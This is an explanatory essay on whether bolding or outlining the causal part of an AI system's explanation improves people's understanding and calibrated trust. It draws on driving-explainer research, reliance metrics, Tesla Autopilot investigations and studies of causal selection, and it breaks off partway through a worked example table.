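# Does highlighting the cause in an AI system's explanation improve understanding and calibrated trust?

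## What is highlighted, and what it is meant to improve

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that builds systems that can explain to people what they do. An explanation may be a sentence, a diagram, a coloured patch on a medical scan or a message on a car's screen. Designers have to decide how it looks as well as what it contains, because a reader with only a few seconds may take in only part of it. They can highlight the part that names the cause with bold type, colour or an outline. Designers who do this hope that people will understand the system better and that their trust in it will more closely match what it can do.

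Suppose an autonomous car is driving along a road with two lanes in its direction. Another car cuts in front of it and begins to slow down, and the autonomous car moves to the other lane. Its passenger asks why. A plain answer might read:

> The car changed lanes because the car in front was slowing down.

With the cause in bold type, the same answer reads:

> The car changed lanes because **the car in front was slowing down**.

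A third version shows the road from above on the passenger's screen. Traffic appears as simple shapes, the car that is slowing down has a bright outline, and the plain sentence is underneath.

The clause about the slowing car is the *causal part* of the explanation, meaning the words, objects or steps that name what made the system act as it did. *Highlighting* makes part of an explanation stand out without changing its content. A near equivalent in research on teaching materials is "cueing". *The more total cognitive load is reduced by cues*, which pools earlier experiments, defines cueing as non-content information, such as arrows, colour coding and highlighting, added to attract a learner's attention. That definition covers both the outlined car and the bold clause.

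### Which cause, and whether there is one

The lane-change scene comes from *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which describes CEMA, a program that writes answers to passengers' questions. CEMA first answered that changing lanes would shorten the time to the destination. It cited the other vehicle, which was slower and decelerating, only when the passenger asked why changing lanes was faster. The first answer is a *teleological explanation*, which explains an action by the goal it serves. The second is a *mechanistic explanation*, which explains an action by the events that caused it. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives an everyday example of each: she opened the door to let her friends in (teleological), or the door opened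 because someone kicked it (mechanistic).

Both answers are causal in the broad sense, so a designer who wants to highlight "the cause" has to choose between them. The goal of arriving sooner is present on nearly every trip, and it helps a passenger guess what the car will do if a road is closed. The slowing car is specific to this moment, and the passenger can check it by looking through the windscreen, which isn't possible with a goal.

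A common way to test for a mechanistic cause is to consider a *counterfactual*, a way things could have gone but did not. If an autonomous car would have stayed in its lane had the car in front kept its speed, then the slowing down made a difference and may be the cause. CEMA applies a version of this test by simulating many ways events could have gone.

Some explanations have no causal part to highlight. "The car stopped because it ground to a halt" is phrased as a cause but only describes the event again. Explanations from driving software can be similarly empty. According to *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which presents a driving model from the chip maker NVIDIA, free-form explanations tend towards vague advice to be cautious and watch out for something, with no driving decision that anyone could act on. To remedy this, the developers trained the model on what they call a Chain of Causation, which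 *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes as linking a driving decision to its causal factors. Bold type could make a text of that kind more useful, but it could do very little for the vague advice.

An explanation can also name the wrong cause. A *faithful explanation* names what determined the system's output. If the car moved over because its software was preparing for an exit, the sentence about the slowing car is unfaithful, even though a car really was slowing down. Highlighting would draw attention to the wrong cause and make it easier to remember.

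Driverless taxis have already used screens to show passengers why the car has stopped. Waymo (2019) described a display with a simplified view of what the car's sensors detect, plus a status message such as "yielding to pedestrians" when the car stops for longer than usual. Passengers could then find those pedestrians in the picture. The company has since added Google's Gemini as a voice assistant, but Waymo (2026) states that the assistant has no access to real-time driving data, so passengers who ask about a lane change cannot expect an answer based on what the sensors recorded.

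### Four changes that studies often mix

Experiments described as tests of "causal explanations" or "highlighted explanations" may alter several things at once. Four alterations matter here.

| Change | One group sees | The other group sees |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a cause | The car changed lanes. | The car changed lanes because the car in front was slowing down. |
| Removing everything else | The road was dry and a lorry was 50 metres behind. The car changed lanes because the car in front was slowing down. | The car changed lanes because the car in front was slowing down. |
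| Highlighting the cause | The car changed lanes because the car in front was slowing down. | The car changed lanes because **the car in front was slowing down**. |
| Labelling the source | The car changed lanes because the car in front was slowing down. | The same sentence, under the notice "Written by the car's software". |

Only highlighting bears directly on whether emphasis helps. Each of the other changes could have an effect that a careless reader would attribute to highlighting.

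Adding a cause gives people information they did not have, so we would expect them to understand more. It may also raise their trust even when the explanation's content does not justify it. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a critical review of the field, cites an experiment in which people took explanations as a general sign of competence instead of judging each one by its content. If the presence of an explanation raises trust in this way, comparing no explanation with an explanation that has the cause in bold cannot isolate the effect of the bold type.

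Removing the rest of an explanation also directs attention to the cause, but it may remove details the reader needs. For example, a passenger might have needed to know about the lorry 50 metres behind to see that the lane change was risky. Highlighting keeps such details in the explanation.

A *source label* identifies who or what produced an explanation, and readers may have opinions about machines or a company that are unrelated to the explanation itself. The CEMA experiment had this problem because its bold type covered whole explanations and also showed participants which ones the program had written.

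Highlighting a cause is harder to separate from adding one in pictures than in text. If a screen shows ten identical cars and no caption, an outline around one of them adds the cause, because nothing else identifies it. To test highlighting alone, both versions need a caption that lets passengers work out which car mattered without the outline. Even in text, bold type adds some information, because it suggests that somebody judged those words important. Textbook readers can usually rely on that suggestion, but when software chooses the words, the suggestion is only as reliable as the software's account of its own behaviour.

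### Understanding and the feeling of it

*Understanding* a system means being able to say correctly why it acted or to predict what it will do. People can feel that they understand a system without being able to do either, and many questionnaires measure only that feeling. On a satisfaction scale, for example, the passenger rates whether the explanation was clear or helpful. In a test of understanding, the passenger sees a new scene, in which the car in front slows down while a motorcycle comes up fast in the next lane, and predicts what the autonomous car will do. This answer can be marked right or wrong.

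*GANterfactual*, a study of explanations for an AI system that reads chest X-rays, measured understanding and satisfaction separately. Participants predicted the system's decision for a given image, then described what they thought it attends to when it predicts pneumonia and when it predicts healthy lungs. They also rated how satisfied they were with the explanations.

The two kinds of measure can give opposite results. Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, gave 231 people the driving rules of a simulated car on a three-lane highway. Each person saw the rules in one of four formats: a decision tree (a branching diagram of yes-or-no conditions), a paragraph of text, a simplified text with indentation, or lines of program-like code. Participants watched four eight-second clips and predicted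 the car's next actions, first without the explanation and then with it. People who had the tree predicted best, getting about 1.3 more of the four predictions right than people who had the simplified text, by the study's regression estimate. Yet participants rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree. The text formats did relatively better among people with little computer science experience.

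All four formats contained the same rules, so the differences came from presentation, which is also what highlighting changes. So if people in a study like the version with bold type, that doesn't show that they understand the car any better.

A passenger who has just read the sentence with its bold clause can answer "Why did the car change lanes?" by repeating the bold words, which shows only that they remember them. Education researchers call this retention and distinguish it from transfer, which is using the material on a new problem. To test transfer, researchers should ask the passenger to name the cause of a manoeuvre that comes with no explanation. *The more total cognitive load is reduced by cues* reports that earlier studies found benefits of cueing for both retention and transfer. This is some reason to expect that highlighting could help with AI explanations, but the evidence is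 indirect because a lesson normally teaches something true, while an AI system's explanation may be false.

### Trust, reliance and capability

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, define *trust* as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. The passenger in the lane-change scene is in this position, because the car might misjudge the gap and the passenger would bear the consequences. *Reliance* is whether the person accepts, checks or overrides the system's action. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, point out that researchers cannot observe trust directly but can observe the behaviour that results from it, such as reliance.

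Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it. People may rely on a driverless taxi they distrust because it has no steering wheel, or take over from a car they trust because they enjoy driving. Studies nevertheless use the word "trust" for both trust and reliance. *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications*, a systematic review, found some papers that measured trust by a single question of the form "I trust this AI system" and others that measured it by how often people agreed with the AI's recommendation.

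*Capability* is how well a system performs a given task under given conditions. The same car may change lanes very well on a dry afternoon and badly in a snowstorm. *Calibrated trust* rises and falls with capability. *Overtrust* is trust above what capability warrants, as when the passenger keeps reading during the snowstorm. *Undertrust* (Lee and See call it distrust) is trust below that level, as when the passenger cancels a safe manoeuvre on the dry afternoon. Walker and colleagues advise researchers and developers to aim for calibrated trust rather than the highest level of trust. An explanation that makes everybody more confident may therefore make calibration worse.

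*Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) expresses these ideas as probabilities. $P_{auto}$ is the probability that the machine does a task successfully, $P_{man}$ is the probability that the person would succeed by hand, and $P_{trust}$ is the person's estimate of $P_{auto}$. In the simplest definition, a person overtrusts the machine when $P_{trust}$ is greater than $P_{auto}$. Because $P_{trust}$ can't be observed directly, Okamura and Yamada inferred overtrust from people's choices. By their criterion, a person overtrusts the machine when they hand it the task, apparently believing it would do better, although $P_{man}$ is greater than $P_{auto}$.

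The behavioural rule makes overtrust observable, but it can mislabel other mistakes as overtrust. Suppose a person knows that a machine succeeds half the time. The person would succeed 75% of the time by hand but believes the figure is 40%, and so hands the task over. The rule counts this as overtrust, although the person judges the machine accurately and only underestimates their own ability. An experiment that infers overtrust from people's choices should therefore also ask them how well they think they would do themselves.

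### What an ideal experiment would look like

In a hypothetical experiment, passengers in a driving simulator experience forty manoeuvres, each with a one-sentence explanation. They are randomly assigned to see the same sentences either in plain text or with the causal part in bold. Most of the manoeuvres are sound. In some, the software makes a mistake, such as taking a car parked beside the road for a slowing car ahead and moving over unnecessarily. In a few others, the manoeuvre is sound but the explanation gives the wrong cause. Before each manoeuvre, passengers can let it go ahead or cancel it, which gives an observed measure of reliance. Afterwards, they see new scenes without explanations, predict the car's next action and name the causes of what it did.

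It would be worth adding a third group who see bold type on words that do not name the cause, such as "changed lanes". If they did as well as the people who saw the cause in bold, the benefit would come from emphasis in general, perhaps because bold type gets people to read the sentence at all.

The experiment needs both sound and mistaken manoeuvres. Suppose that passengers who read plain sentences let 90% of the sound manoeuvres and 60% of the mistaken ones go ahead. If bold type raised these figures to 95% and 65%, passengers would be more compliant but not noticeably better at telling the two apart. If it left the first figure at 90% and lowered the second to 40%, it would help passengers catch mistakes without making them reject more sound manoeuvres. If the car were always right, the experiment could not distinguish these outcomes, and any rise in acceptance would look like a success.

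Separate studies have already done most of what the ideal experiment requires. Okamura and Yamada had participants inspect roads for potholes with a simulated drone whose automatic inspection was 90% reliable in good weather and 50% reliable in bad, and recorded at each checkpoint whether people used it or did the inspection by hand. Their experiment varied capability and observed reliance, but it did not compare explanations. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed 418 people 15 skin-lesion cases each, with correct and incorrect AI predictions in every set, and compared their judgments with the system's accuracy on the cases they had seen. Every case came with a map of the image regions that most influenced the prediction, so the study could not show what the map contributed. It also collected ratings rather than observing choices, and participants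 found it hard to separate their trust in a prediction from their estimate of its accuracy, which is another reason to observe choices. Tambwekar and Gombolay's prediction task provides the test of understanding, but their participants never had to decide whether to let the car proceed.

Even the ideal version of the experiment would need an error rate far above that of a real car, because a good autonomous car makes mistakes so rarely that a participant might sit in the simulator for days without seeing one. The extra errors would probably make passengers warier. The comparison between plain and bold sentences would still be fair, because both groups would see the same errors, but the overall level of trust in the simulator would be weak evidence of the level on the road.

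## Why trust should match what a system can do

Researchers who studied autopilots and factory controllers developed terms for the problems that arise when people trust a machine too much or too little. Lee and See take two of these terms from work that Parasuraman and Riley published in 1997. *Misuse* means relying on automation where it isn't appropriate, and *disuse* means rejecting automation that could help. In one case of misuse, the pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted their autopilot and didn't take over even as it crashed the aircraft. In another, the navigation system on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Disuse occurred in paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers that could have improved their work.

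Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, credit Muir (1987) with the idea of calibrated trust and add that a person who has it would neither misuse nor disuse a system. Lee and See's diagram shows that overtrust may lead to misuse and distrust to disuse. Trust does not always determine use, because an operator can trust a machine and still have no time to switch it on.

Trust can also be right on average but wrong on most occasions, so Lee and See add two further properties. *Resolution* is how much trust changes when capability changes. For example, resolution is poor if a car handles 99% of lane changes well on a dry road and 60% in snow, but a passenger's confidence drops only from 90% to 85% when it starts snowing. *Specificity* is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A driver with high specificity might trust a car to keep its lane on a motorway but not to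 park, and might stop trusting it on the motorway in fog. Lee and See advise designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust".

### Why more trust can gain nothing

Suppose a program tells a nurse whether a wrist X-ray shows a fracture, and she can accept its answer or judge the image herself. In this invented example, the program is right in 90% of routine cases and 60% of hard ones, such as wrists with an old, healed break. Half the cases are hard. Working alone, the nurse is right in 75% of both routine and hard cases.

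Out of 100 cases, the program gets 45 of the 50 routine ones and 30 of the 50 hard ones right. The nurse gets 75 correct results whether she accepts every answer or ignores the program. If she accepts its answers in routine cases and judges the hard ones herself, she can expect 82.5 correct results, 45 from the program and 37.5 of her own. If she accepts its answers only in hard cases, she can expect 67.5, fewer than if she ignored the program.

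Accepting answers at random doesn't help either. She can expect 75 correct results whether she accepts two in five or four in five. A more persuasive display that doubled her acceptance rate for right and wrong answers alike would make no difference to her patients.

She could do better still if she could recognise individual mistakes. If she accepted the program's 75 right answers and replaced its 25 wrong ones with her own judgments, she could expect 93.75 correct results. No real nurse would manage that, partly because she would often misread the same images as the program. But an explanation of the cause could be most useful for spotting these individual mistakes. If the program gives a healed break as its reason for reporting a new fracture, she can see that this answer is mistaken, which she couldn't tell just from knowing that the program does worse on hard cases.

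### How to measure reliance

If researchers know which of a system's answers were right, they can sort every decision into one of four cells. For the nurse who accepts answers only in routine cases, the cells look like this:

| | Nurse accepts the answer | Nurse rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Program is right | 45 | 30 |
| Program is wrong | 5 | 20 |

The 5 wrong answers she accepted are cases of overreliance, and the 30 right answers she rejected are cases of underreliance. The counts depend partly on how often the program errs, so it is more informative to calculate an acceptance rate for each row. She accepted 60% of the right answers (45 of 75) and 20% of the wrong ones (5 of 25), a difference of 40 percentage points. The other ways of using the program compare as follows:

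| What the nurse does | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 0 | 75% |
| Accepts nothing | 0% | 0% | 0 | 75% |
| Accepts 80% at random | 80% | 80% | 0 | 75% |
| Accepts routine cases only | 60% | 20% | 40 | 82.5% |
| Accepts hard cases only | 40% | 80% | −40 | 67.5% |

A short formula shows why the difference matters so much here. Let $s$ be the system's accuracy, $p$ the person's accuracy when working alone, $h$ the share of right answers the person accepts and $f$ the share of wrong answers they accept. If the person is equally accurate whether or not the system has made a mistake, their expected final accuracy is

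$$A = p + s(1-p)h - (1-s)pf.$$

The $h$ term is the gain from accepting right answers when the person would have been wrong, and the $f$ term is the loss from accepting wrong answers when the person would have been right. In the example, $s$ and $p$ are both 0.75, so $h$ and $f$ have the same weight (0.1875) and the result depends only on the difference between them.

Suppose that something makes the person more trusting in general, so that $h$ and $f$ rise by the same amount. The final accuracy then changes by that amount multiplied by $s - p$. This helps when the system is more accurate than the person, does harm when it is less accurate, and has no effect when they are equally accurate. Experiments on explanations therefore need to measure how well participants do alone to tell whether a rise in acceptance was good for them.

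The difference between the two rates is an imperfect measure because it also depends on how readily a person accepts answers in general. Signal detection theory, which studies how well people or machines pick out signals from noise, offers a measure that separates this readiness from the ability to tell right answers from wrong. This measure, called sensitivity or $d'$, is calculated for reliance as $d' = z(h) - z(f)$, where $z$ converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. A person who accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate has a $d'$ of zero. The nurse who accepts only routine cases has a $d'$ of about 1.1. If she kept that sensitivity but became more willing to accept answers, so that she accepted 95% of the right ones, she would also accept about 71% of the wrong ones. The difference would shrink from 40 points to 24, although she would be no worse at telling right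 answers from wrong. Okamura and Yamada used the same measure to describe their simulated drone, whose $d'$ for detecting potholes was 1.8 in good weather and 0.1 in bad, barely better than guessing.

All of these measures treat every mistake as equally serious. In a car, cancelling a safe lane change may delay the trip by a few seconds, while accepting a dangerous one may kill someone. Studies of vehicles should therefore report both acceptance rates as well as the difference between them, so that readers can weigh the errors themselves.

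### What a trust score leaves out

Many experiments measure trust with a questionnaire and report that one group's average was higher. This can't show that the group was better calibrated. Suppose researchers ask three groups of nurses how often they expect the fracture program to be right:

| Group | Expected in routine cases (actual: 90%) | Expected in hard cases (actual: 60%) | Average expectation | Average error (points) |
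|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain explanations | 70% | 70% | 70% | 15 |
| Bold explanations | 80% | 80% | 80% | 15 |
| Training on hard cases | 85% | 65% | 75% | 5 |

Bold type has raised trust by ten points but has not brought it closer to the program's performance. The nurses who had training trust the program less than the bold-type group does, and their trust is much better calibrated.

A group's average expectation can match a program's accuracy even when everyone in the group is wrong. If half of a group of nurses expected the program to be right 50% of the time and the other half expected it never to fail, their average would be 75%, which is the program's overall accuracy, but every nurse would be off by 25 points. Most trust questionnaires also don't give scores as percentages. No success rate corresponds to a 5 out of 7 on "I trust this system", so researchers can't compare that score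 with the system's accuracy.

People can come to trust a system more as they use it, even as their knowledge of its limits gets worse. Walker and colleagues describe a study in which 15 drivers used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead, for the first time. The drivers read the relevant part of the owner's manual and then drove the same route ten times over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive, levelled off after the fifth and never fell substantially. This was partly because they learned that the system works, but the study also found that they forgot limitations they had read about and never met on the road. Walker and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure experience by the range of situations a driver has been in, because driving a long way on an easy motorway teaches a driver very little about how the system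 performs in snow.

A high trust score doesn't prove overtrust either. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment in which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman gave people a questionnaire about complacency, meaning a general tendency to trust automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people with high scores detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for people with low scores. Lee and See suggest, as a possibility for further research, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to a system's capability.

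### Drivers who relied too much on Autopilot

The best-documented case of overtrust in a consumer product comes from the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which investigated Tesla's Autopilot. This driver-assistance system controls speed and following distance and steers the car within its lane, but the driver must supervise it constantly and take over when necessary.

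NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the investigation, covers 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. The investigators excluded 489 for reasons such as another vehicle being at fault, Autopilot being off or there being too little data. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. In another 145 the car left the road in slippery conditions, and in 111 it left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering. NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. It concluded that there was a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do.

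The timing of the crashes strongly suggests that many of these drivers weren't watching the road. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), investigators could work out how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the frontal crashes. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them and for more than ten in 19. In a separate count of 135 incidents, 82% of drivers either never braked or braked less than a second before impact. These drivers had met Tesla's requirements for showing that they were paying attention, which were evidently too easy to satisfy at that time.

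NHTSA blamed the system's design for much of this. Autopilot was easy to switch on and did a great deal of the driving, which encouraged confidence, but its checks on the driver's attention were weak. It resisted drivers who tried to adjust the steering by hand and switched off the automatic steering if they persisted, whereas other manufacturers' systems let drivers steer and then resumed. NHTSA also objected to the name "Autopilot", which may lead drivers to think the car can do more than it can. Competitors preferred words such as "assist" or "team".

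Overtrust is a reasonable interpretation of the frontal crashes, but NHTSA inferred it from behaviour and never measured what the drivers believed. Some of them may have known that Autopilot could fail and looked at their phones anyway. The crashes in slippery conditions fit Lee and See's idea of specificity, since drivers were using Autopilot on roads where Tesla advised against it, perhaps because it had worked well on dry ones. The accidental switch-offs involve a different kind of error, because those drivers may have had a fair idea of what automatic steering can do but not realised that it was off. A display could correct that misunderstanding, but it would have to be fast, because 43 of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA examined in detail happened less than five seconds after the driver overrode the steering.

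We can't tell from the investigation how common overtrust was among Tesla drivers. When an attentive driver corrects the car in time, there is no crash to report. NHTSA also found that Tesla didn't know about every crash involving Autopilot, because its cars mostly transmitted data on crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device. Only 18% of the crashes that US police reported in 2021 set off an airbag, so NHTSA relied on the circumstances of individual crashes as well as on counts.

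Tesla responded in December 2023 with a recall of over two million cars and a software change meant to strengthen the warnings and make it clearer which functions were on. When NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, it opened another into whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes as grounds for concern, and notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse it. By January 2026, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars, or almost 99%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This figure counts installations, so it doesn't show whether drivers' trust in the system changed.

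In 2026 the regulator stepped up an earlier investigation into a related problem in Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), which drivers must also supervise. NHTSA (2026) opened an engineering analysis of whether FSD can detect that poor visibility has degraded its performance and alert the driver in time to respond. CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature* reports that the analysis covers about 3.2 million cars and that this stage typically comes before a potential recall. In July, NHTSA asked Tesla for more data in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

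This inquiry is about the conditions for calibrated trust, because drivers can hardly lower their trust at the right moment if the car doesn't detect that its cameras' view has deteriorated, or warns them too late. NHTSA had not reached a finding at that stage, so the inquiry isn't evidence that FSD drivers overtrust the system. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026), which draws on redacted federal records, calls for the same caution. That a system was on during a crash doesn't show what the driver believed about it, or whether an attentive driver could have prevented the crash.

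### Where people should trust a system more

In many situations, the bigger problem is that people trust a capable system too little. Suppose the fracture program, with the same accuracy as before, is used by a trainee who is right in only 55% of cases when working alone. Ignoring the program gives 55 correct results out of 100, and accepting its answers only in routine cases gives 72.5. Accepting all its answers gives 75, because the program is slightly better than the trainee even in hard cases. Anything that made the trainee more willing to accept the program's answers would improve the results, and it would also improve calibration if the trainee had underestimated the program.

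The trainee example also shows a limit of the reliance measures. Accepting only routine cases produces a 40-point difference between the acceptance rates, while accepting everything produces no difference. A researcher who looked only at this difference would recommend accepting only routine cases, even though that is the worse policy.

The argument for raising trust in autonomous vehicles rests on how many people might benefit. Walker and colleagues note that researchers expect automated vehicles to reduce road accidents drastically. Suppose, again with invented figures, that human drivers have ten serious crashes for every 10 million kilometres, driverless cars have four, and the people of a city travel 100 million kilometres a year. If distrust kept the driverless share of travel at 30%, the city would have 82 serious crashes a year. If that share rose to 70%, it would have 58. People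 who refused to use the safer cars because they misjudged the risk would be undertrusting them, and their mistake would cause 24 more serious crashes a year.

In *From perceived typicality of in-vehicle stylistic cues to autonomous vehicle acceptance*, Pan, Qin and colleagues (2026) describe limited public acceptance as a major barrier to autonomous driving. They asked 202 people to judge how well examples of driving styles, car interiors and screen designs represented their intended styles. People who gave higher ratings also felt more able to use an autonomous vehicle and were more inclined to do so, but the ratings were not directly associated with greater trust. When all three kinds of design were analyzed together, only screen design was independently associated with feeling able to use the car. Because the survey was done at one point in time, it can't show that screen design changes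 people's minds. If it did, that would be welcome only if the car were safe, which a survey of acceptance can't determine.

The case for using automated driving more widely doesn't justify supervising it less. A driver might be right that a supervised system makes the journey safer, but wrong to conclude that it no longer needs supervising. Walker and colleagues expect misconceptions about what a car can do to become more common as the technology improves, since drivers will see fewer failures and may underestimate how likely they are and how serious they could be.

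People should also leave some decisions to a machine. Lee and See recommend giving automation final authority over some time-critical decisions. If a car must brake within a few tenths of a second, letting a passenger cancel the braking would make the car less safe, however well the screen explained the danger.

### Trust when nobody can check everything

A more basic defence of trust is that people can't do without it. In Lee and See's account, trust guides reliance when a machine is too complex for anyone to understand completely, or when a situation arises that no procedure covers. It also replaces supervision where direct observation is impractical. A passenger can't inspect the calculations behind a lane change, and even an engineer couldn't during the journey. If people needed complete explanations before relying on a system, they would rely on very few systems.

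This limits what any explanation can achieve, but explanations can still help, because people need evidence on which to base their trust. Lee and See divide that evidence into three kinds. *Performance* is what the system does and how reliably. *Process* is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. *Purpose* is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as the designers intended. An explanation that names the slowing car in front is evidence about process, for one manoeuvre. The passenger has to infer the rest, for instance that a car that detects one slowing vehicle will probably detect the next. A record of past lane changes, or a score for the system's confidence, bears more directly on performance.

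Making the process easier to follow may require a simpler system, and Lee and See suggest that this could sometimes be worth a loss of capability. For example, a simpler version of the nurse's program might be right in 88% of routine cases and 56% of hard ones, or 72% overall, but work in a way that lets her recognise the hard cases. If she judged those cases herself and accepted the program's answers in the rest, she would be right 81.5% of the time. If she couldn't recognise the hard cases with the original program and accepted all its answers, she would be right 75% of the time. The original program would still be better for the trainee, who gains from accepting its answers in both kinds of case.

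A display's appearance can affect trust for reasons unrelated to what the system can do. Lee and See report that more realistic images led people to trust a target-detection aid more and to rely more on what it pointed out. Pilots were more likely to follow an aid's advice blindly when it included detailed pictures, and cool colours and a balanced layout could increase trust in websites. Highlighting a cause could also increase trust by making an explanation look precise and professional, whatever its quality.

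Visual emphasis has improved people's judgment when it showed how reliable information was. In an experiment that Lee and See describe, Montgomery and Sorkin varied the brightness of several sources of information according to their reliability, and participants gave more weight to the reliable ones. Okamura and Yamada's drone experiment suggests that timing also matters. An indicator always showed how reliable the automatic inspection was, yet people who relied too much on the inspection in bad weather didn't change their behaviour. Other groups also received a warning when they repeatedly chose the automatic inspection although they could have done better by hand. Each group's warning was either a red triangle, a falling tone, a written message or a drone with cartoon eyes. These warnings changed people's choices, and one group had a significantly higher $d'$ than the group without warnings.

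The warnings carried a message as well as attracting attention, so the experiment didn't test highlighting alone. They also appeared only when someone was relying on the drone too much. Bold type on the cause of every answer looks the same whether the answer is right or wrong, so it can improve calibration only if the bolded words help the reader tell right answers from wrong ones.

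## How a system finds the cause it highlights

A system has to find the cause of its action before it can highlight it, but a single action has many causes. A self-driving car may change lanes because the car in front slowed down, but the next lane also had to be clear, the passenger's destination had to lie further along the road, and the road had to exist. An explanation that listed every cause would be too long to read, and highlighting them all would make none stand out. Designers need a way to pick one or two of the many real causes.

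Psychologists call picking out one of an event's several causes as "the" cause *causal selection*. Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, distinguish it from deciding whether something had any influence at all. In their example, lightning strikes a dead tree and the forest burns. The colour of the trees had no influence on the fire. The fire needed both the lightning and the oxygen in the air, but people say that the lightning caused it.

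Explanation software can highlight something that didn't cause the event, such as the colour of the trees in a forest fire. It can also highlight a real cause, such as oxygen, that doesn't help people predict when another fire will happen.

### How people choose among causes

Quillien and Lucas explain these choices with the *counterfactual effect size model*. According to the model, people imagine other ways the situation could have gone, favouring those that are likely and close to what happened. The more strongly a factor correlates with the outcome across these alternatives, the more people treat it as the cause. Many of the alternatives have no lightning, and in those the forest usually survives. Oxygen is present in nearly all the alternatives, with or without a fire, so its correlation with the fire is weak.

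Quillien and Lucas illustrate the model with a game of chance. Alice draws one ball from each of two boxes and wins only if both balls are coloured. The first box holds one green ball and nine black ones, and the second holds four blue balls and six black ones. She draws the green ball and a blue one, so she wins.

A person who imagines another round sometimes copies what happened and sometimes draws afresh. Let $s$ be the chance of copying and $p$ the ordinary probability of something that did happen. It then turns up in the imagined rounds with probability

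$$q = s + (1-s)p.$$

A value of $s = 0.73$ best fitted the judgments of Quillien and Lucas's participants. With that value, the green ball appears in about 76% of imagined rounds and the blue ball in about 84%. The model then calculates the correlation between each draw and winning. A correlation is 1 when two things occur only together, and 0 when one makes no difference to how often the other occurs. Here it is about 0.75 for the green ball and 0.58 for the blue one, so the model predicts that people will give the green ball, the less likely draw, more of the credit.

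People don't always favour the unlikely event. In another pair of experiments, players drew one ball from each of three urns and needed two coloured balls to win. Each urn held 20 balls, of which one, ten or 19 were coloured. When a player drew three coloured balls, participants gave most credit to the draw from the urn with ten. They rated it 6.5 on a scale from 1 to 9, against 5.5 for the least likely draw and 5.1 for the likeliest. When the player drew a black ball from the urn with 19 coloured balls but still won, participants gave most credit to the least likely draw (7.7, against 6.4 for the draw from the urn with ten). The rules and odds were the same in both experiments, so a program that always highlighted the rarest event would often pick a cause that people find unnatural.

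In one alternative to Quillien and Lucas's model, people separately weigh whether a factor was necessary for the outcome and whether it is generally sufficient. This alternative fitted one of Quillien and Lucas's experiments slightly better than their own model did. *Assessing alternative models of counterfactual reasoning* (2026) presents another, the Exogenous Sampler, which did as well as the leading models on a realistic situation with uncertain links between events. The new model also specifies the mental steps that lead to a judgment, which Quillien and Lucas leave open.

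*Counterfactual Simulation in Causal Cognition* notes that other critics think an account of causation doesn't need counterfactuals. One such view is that a cause passes force to its effect. Quillien and Lucas tested this with a pinball game in which a top flipper sends the ball to one of two lower flippers, and the player wins if the ball ends up in a blue bucket. Participants rated how much the top flipper had caused a win. Their average rating was 7.1 when the lower flipper the ball didn't go to pointed away from a bucket, and about 5 when it pointed towards one. No force passed through that flipper, but its position determined what would have happened if the ball had gone the other way.

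All of these participants knew the rules of the games they judged. Their answers show which of several real causes people find natural to name, and a designer can aim for a program that names the same ones. But the program also has to identify the real causes of its own action, and studies of human judgment can't show what those were.

### How CEMA looks for a cause

Gyevnar and colleagues based CEMA, their program for answering passengers' questions, on the counterfactual effect size model. To explain a lane change by what other vehicles did, CEMA goes through these steps:

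1. It rolls the recorded traffic back to a moment before the lane change. It goes back as far as the start of the car's previous action, so that this action could also turn out differently.
2. It simulates what could have happened from that moment, 100 times over. In each simulated world it draws the other vehicles' destinations and routes at random, with likelier ones coming up more often, and the car's planning software decides what the autonomous car does.
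3. It records whether the lane change happened again in each world.
4. It describes each world by a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether a particular vehicle slowed down, stopped, turned or was slower than the autonomous car.
5. It fits a formula (a logistic regression) that predicts from all the features together whether the lane change happens, and ranks the features by their weight in the formula.
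6. It turns the highest-ranked features into an English sentence.

CEMA separates what happened before the lane change from what happened during and after it. If the two periods were averaged together, a vehicle that cuts in quickly and then brakes might seem neither fast nor slow. By separating them, CEMA found that the other vehicle had cut in and then slowed down. For the last step, Gyevnar and colleagues chose a rule-based sentence generator over a neural one, partly because neural generators can make things up.

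Suppose that in a simplified, invented case the 100 simulated worlds look like this:

| What happens in the simulated world | Car changes lanes | Car stays in lane |
|---|---|---|
| The car in front slows down | 45 | 5 |
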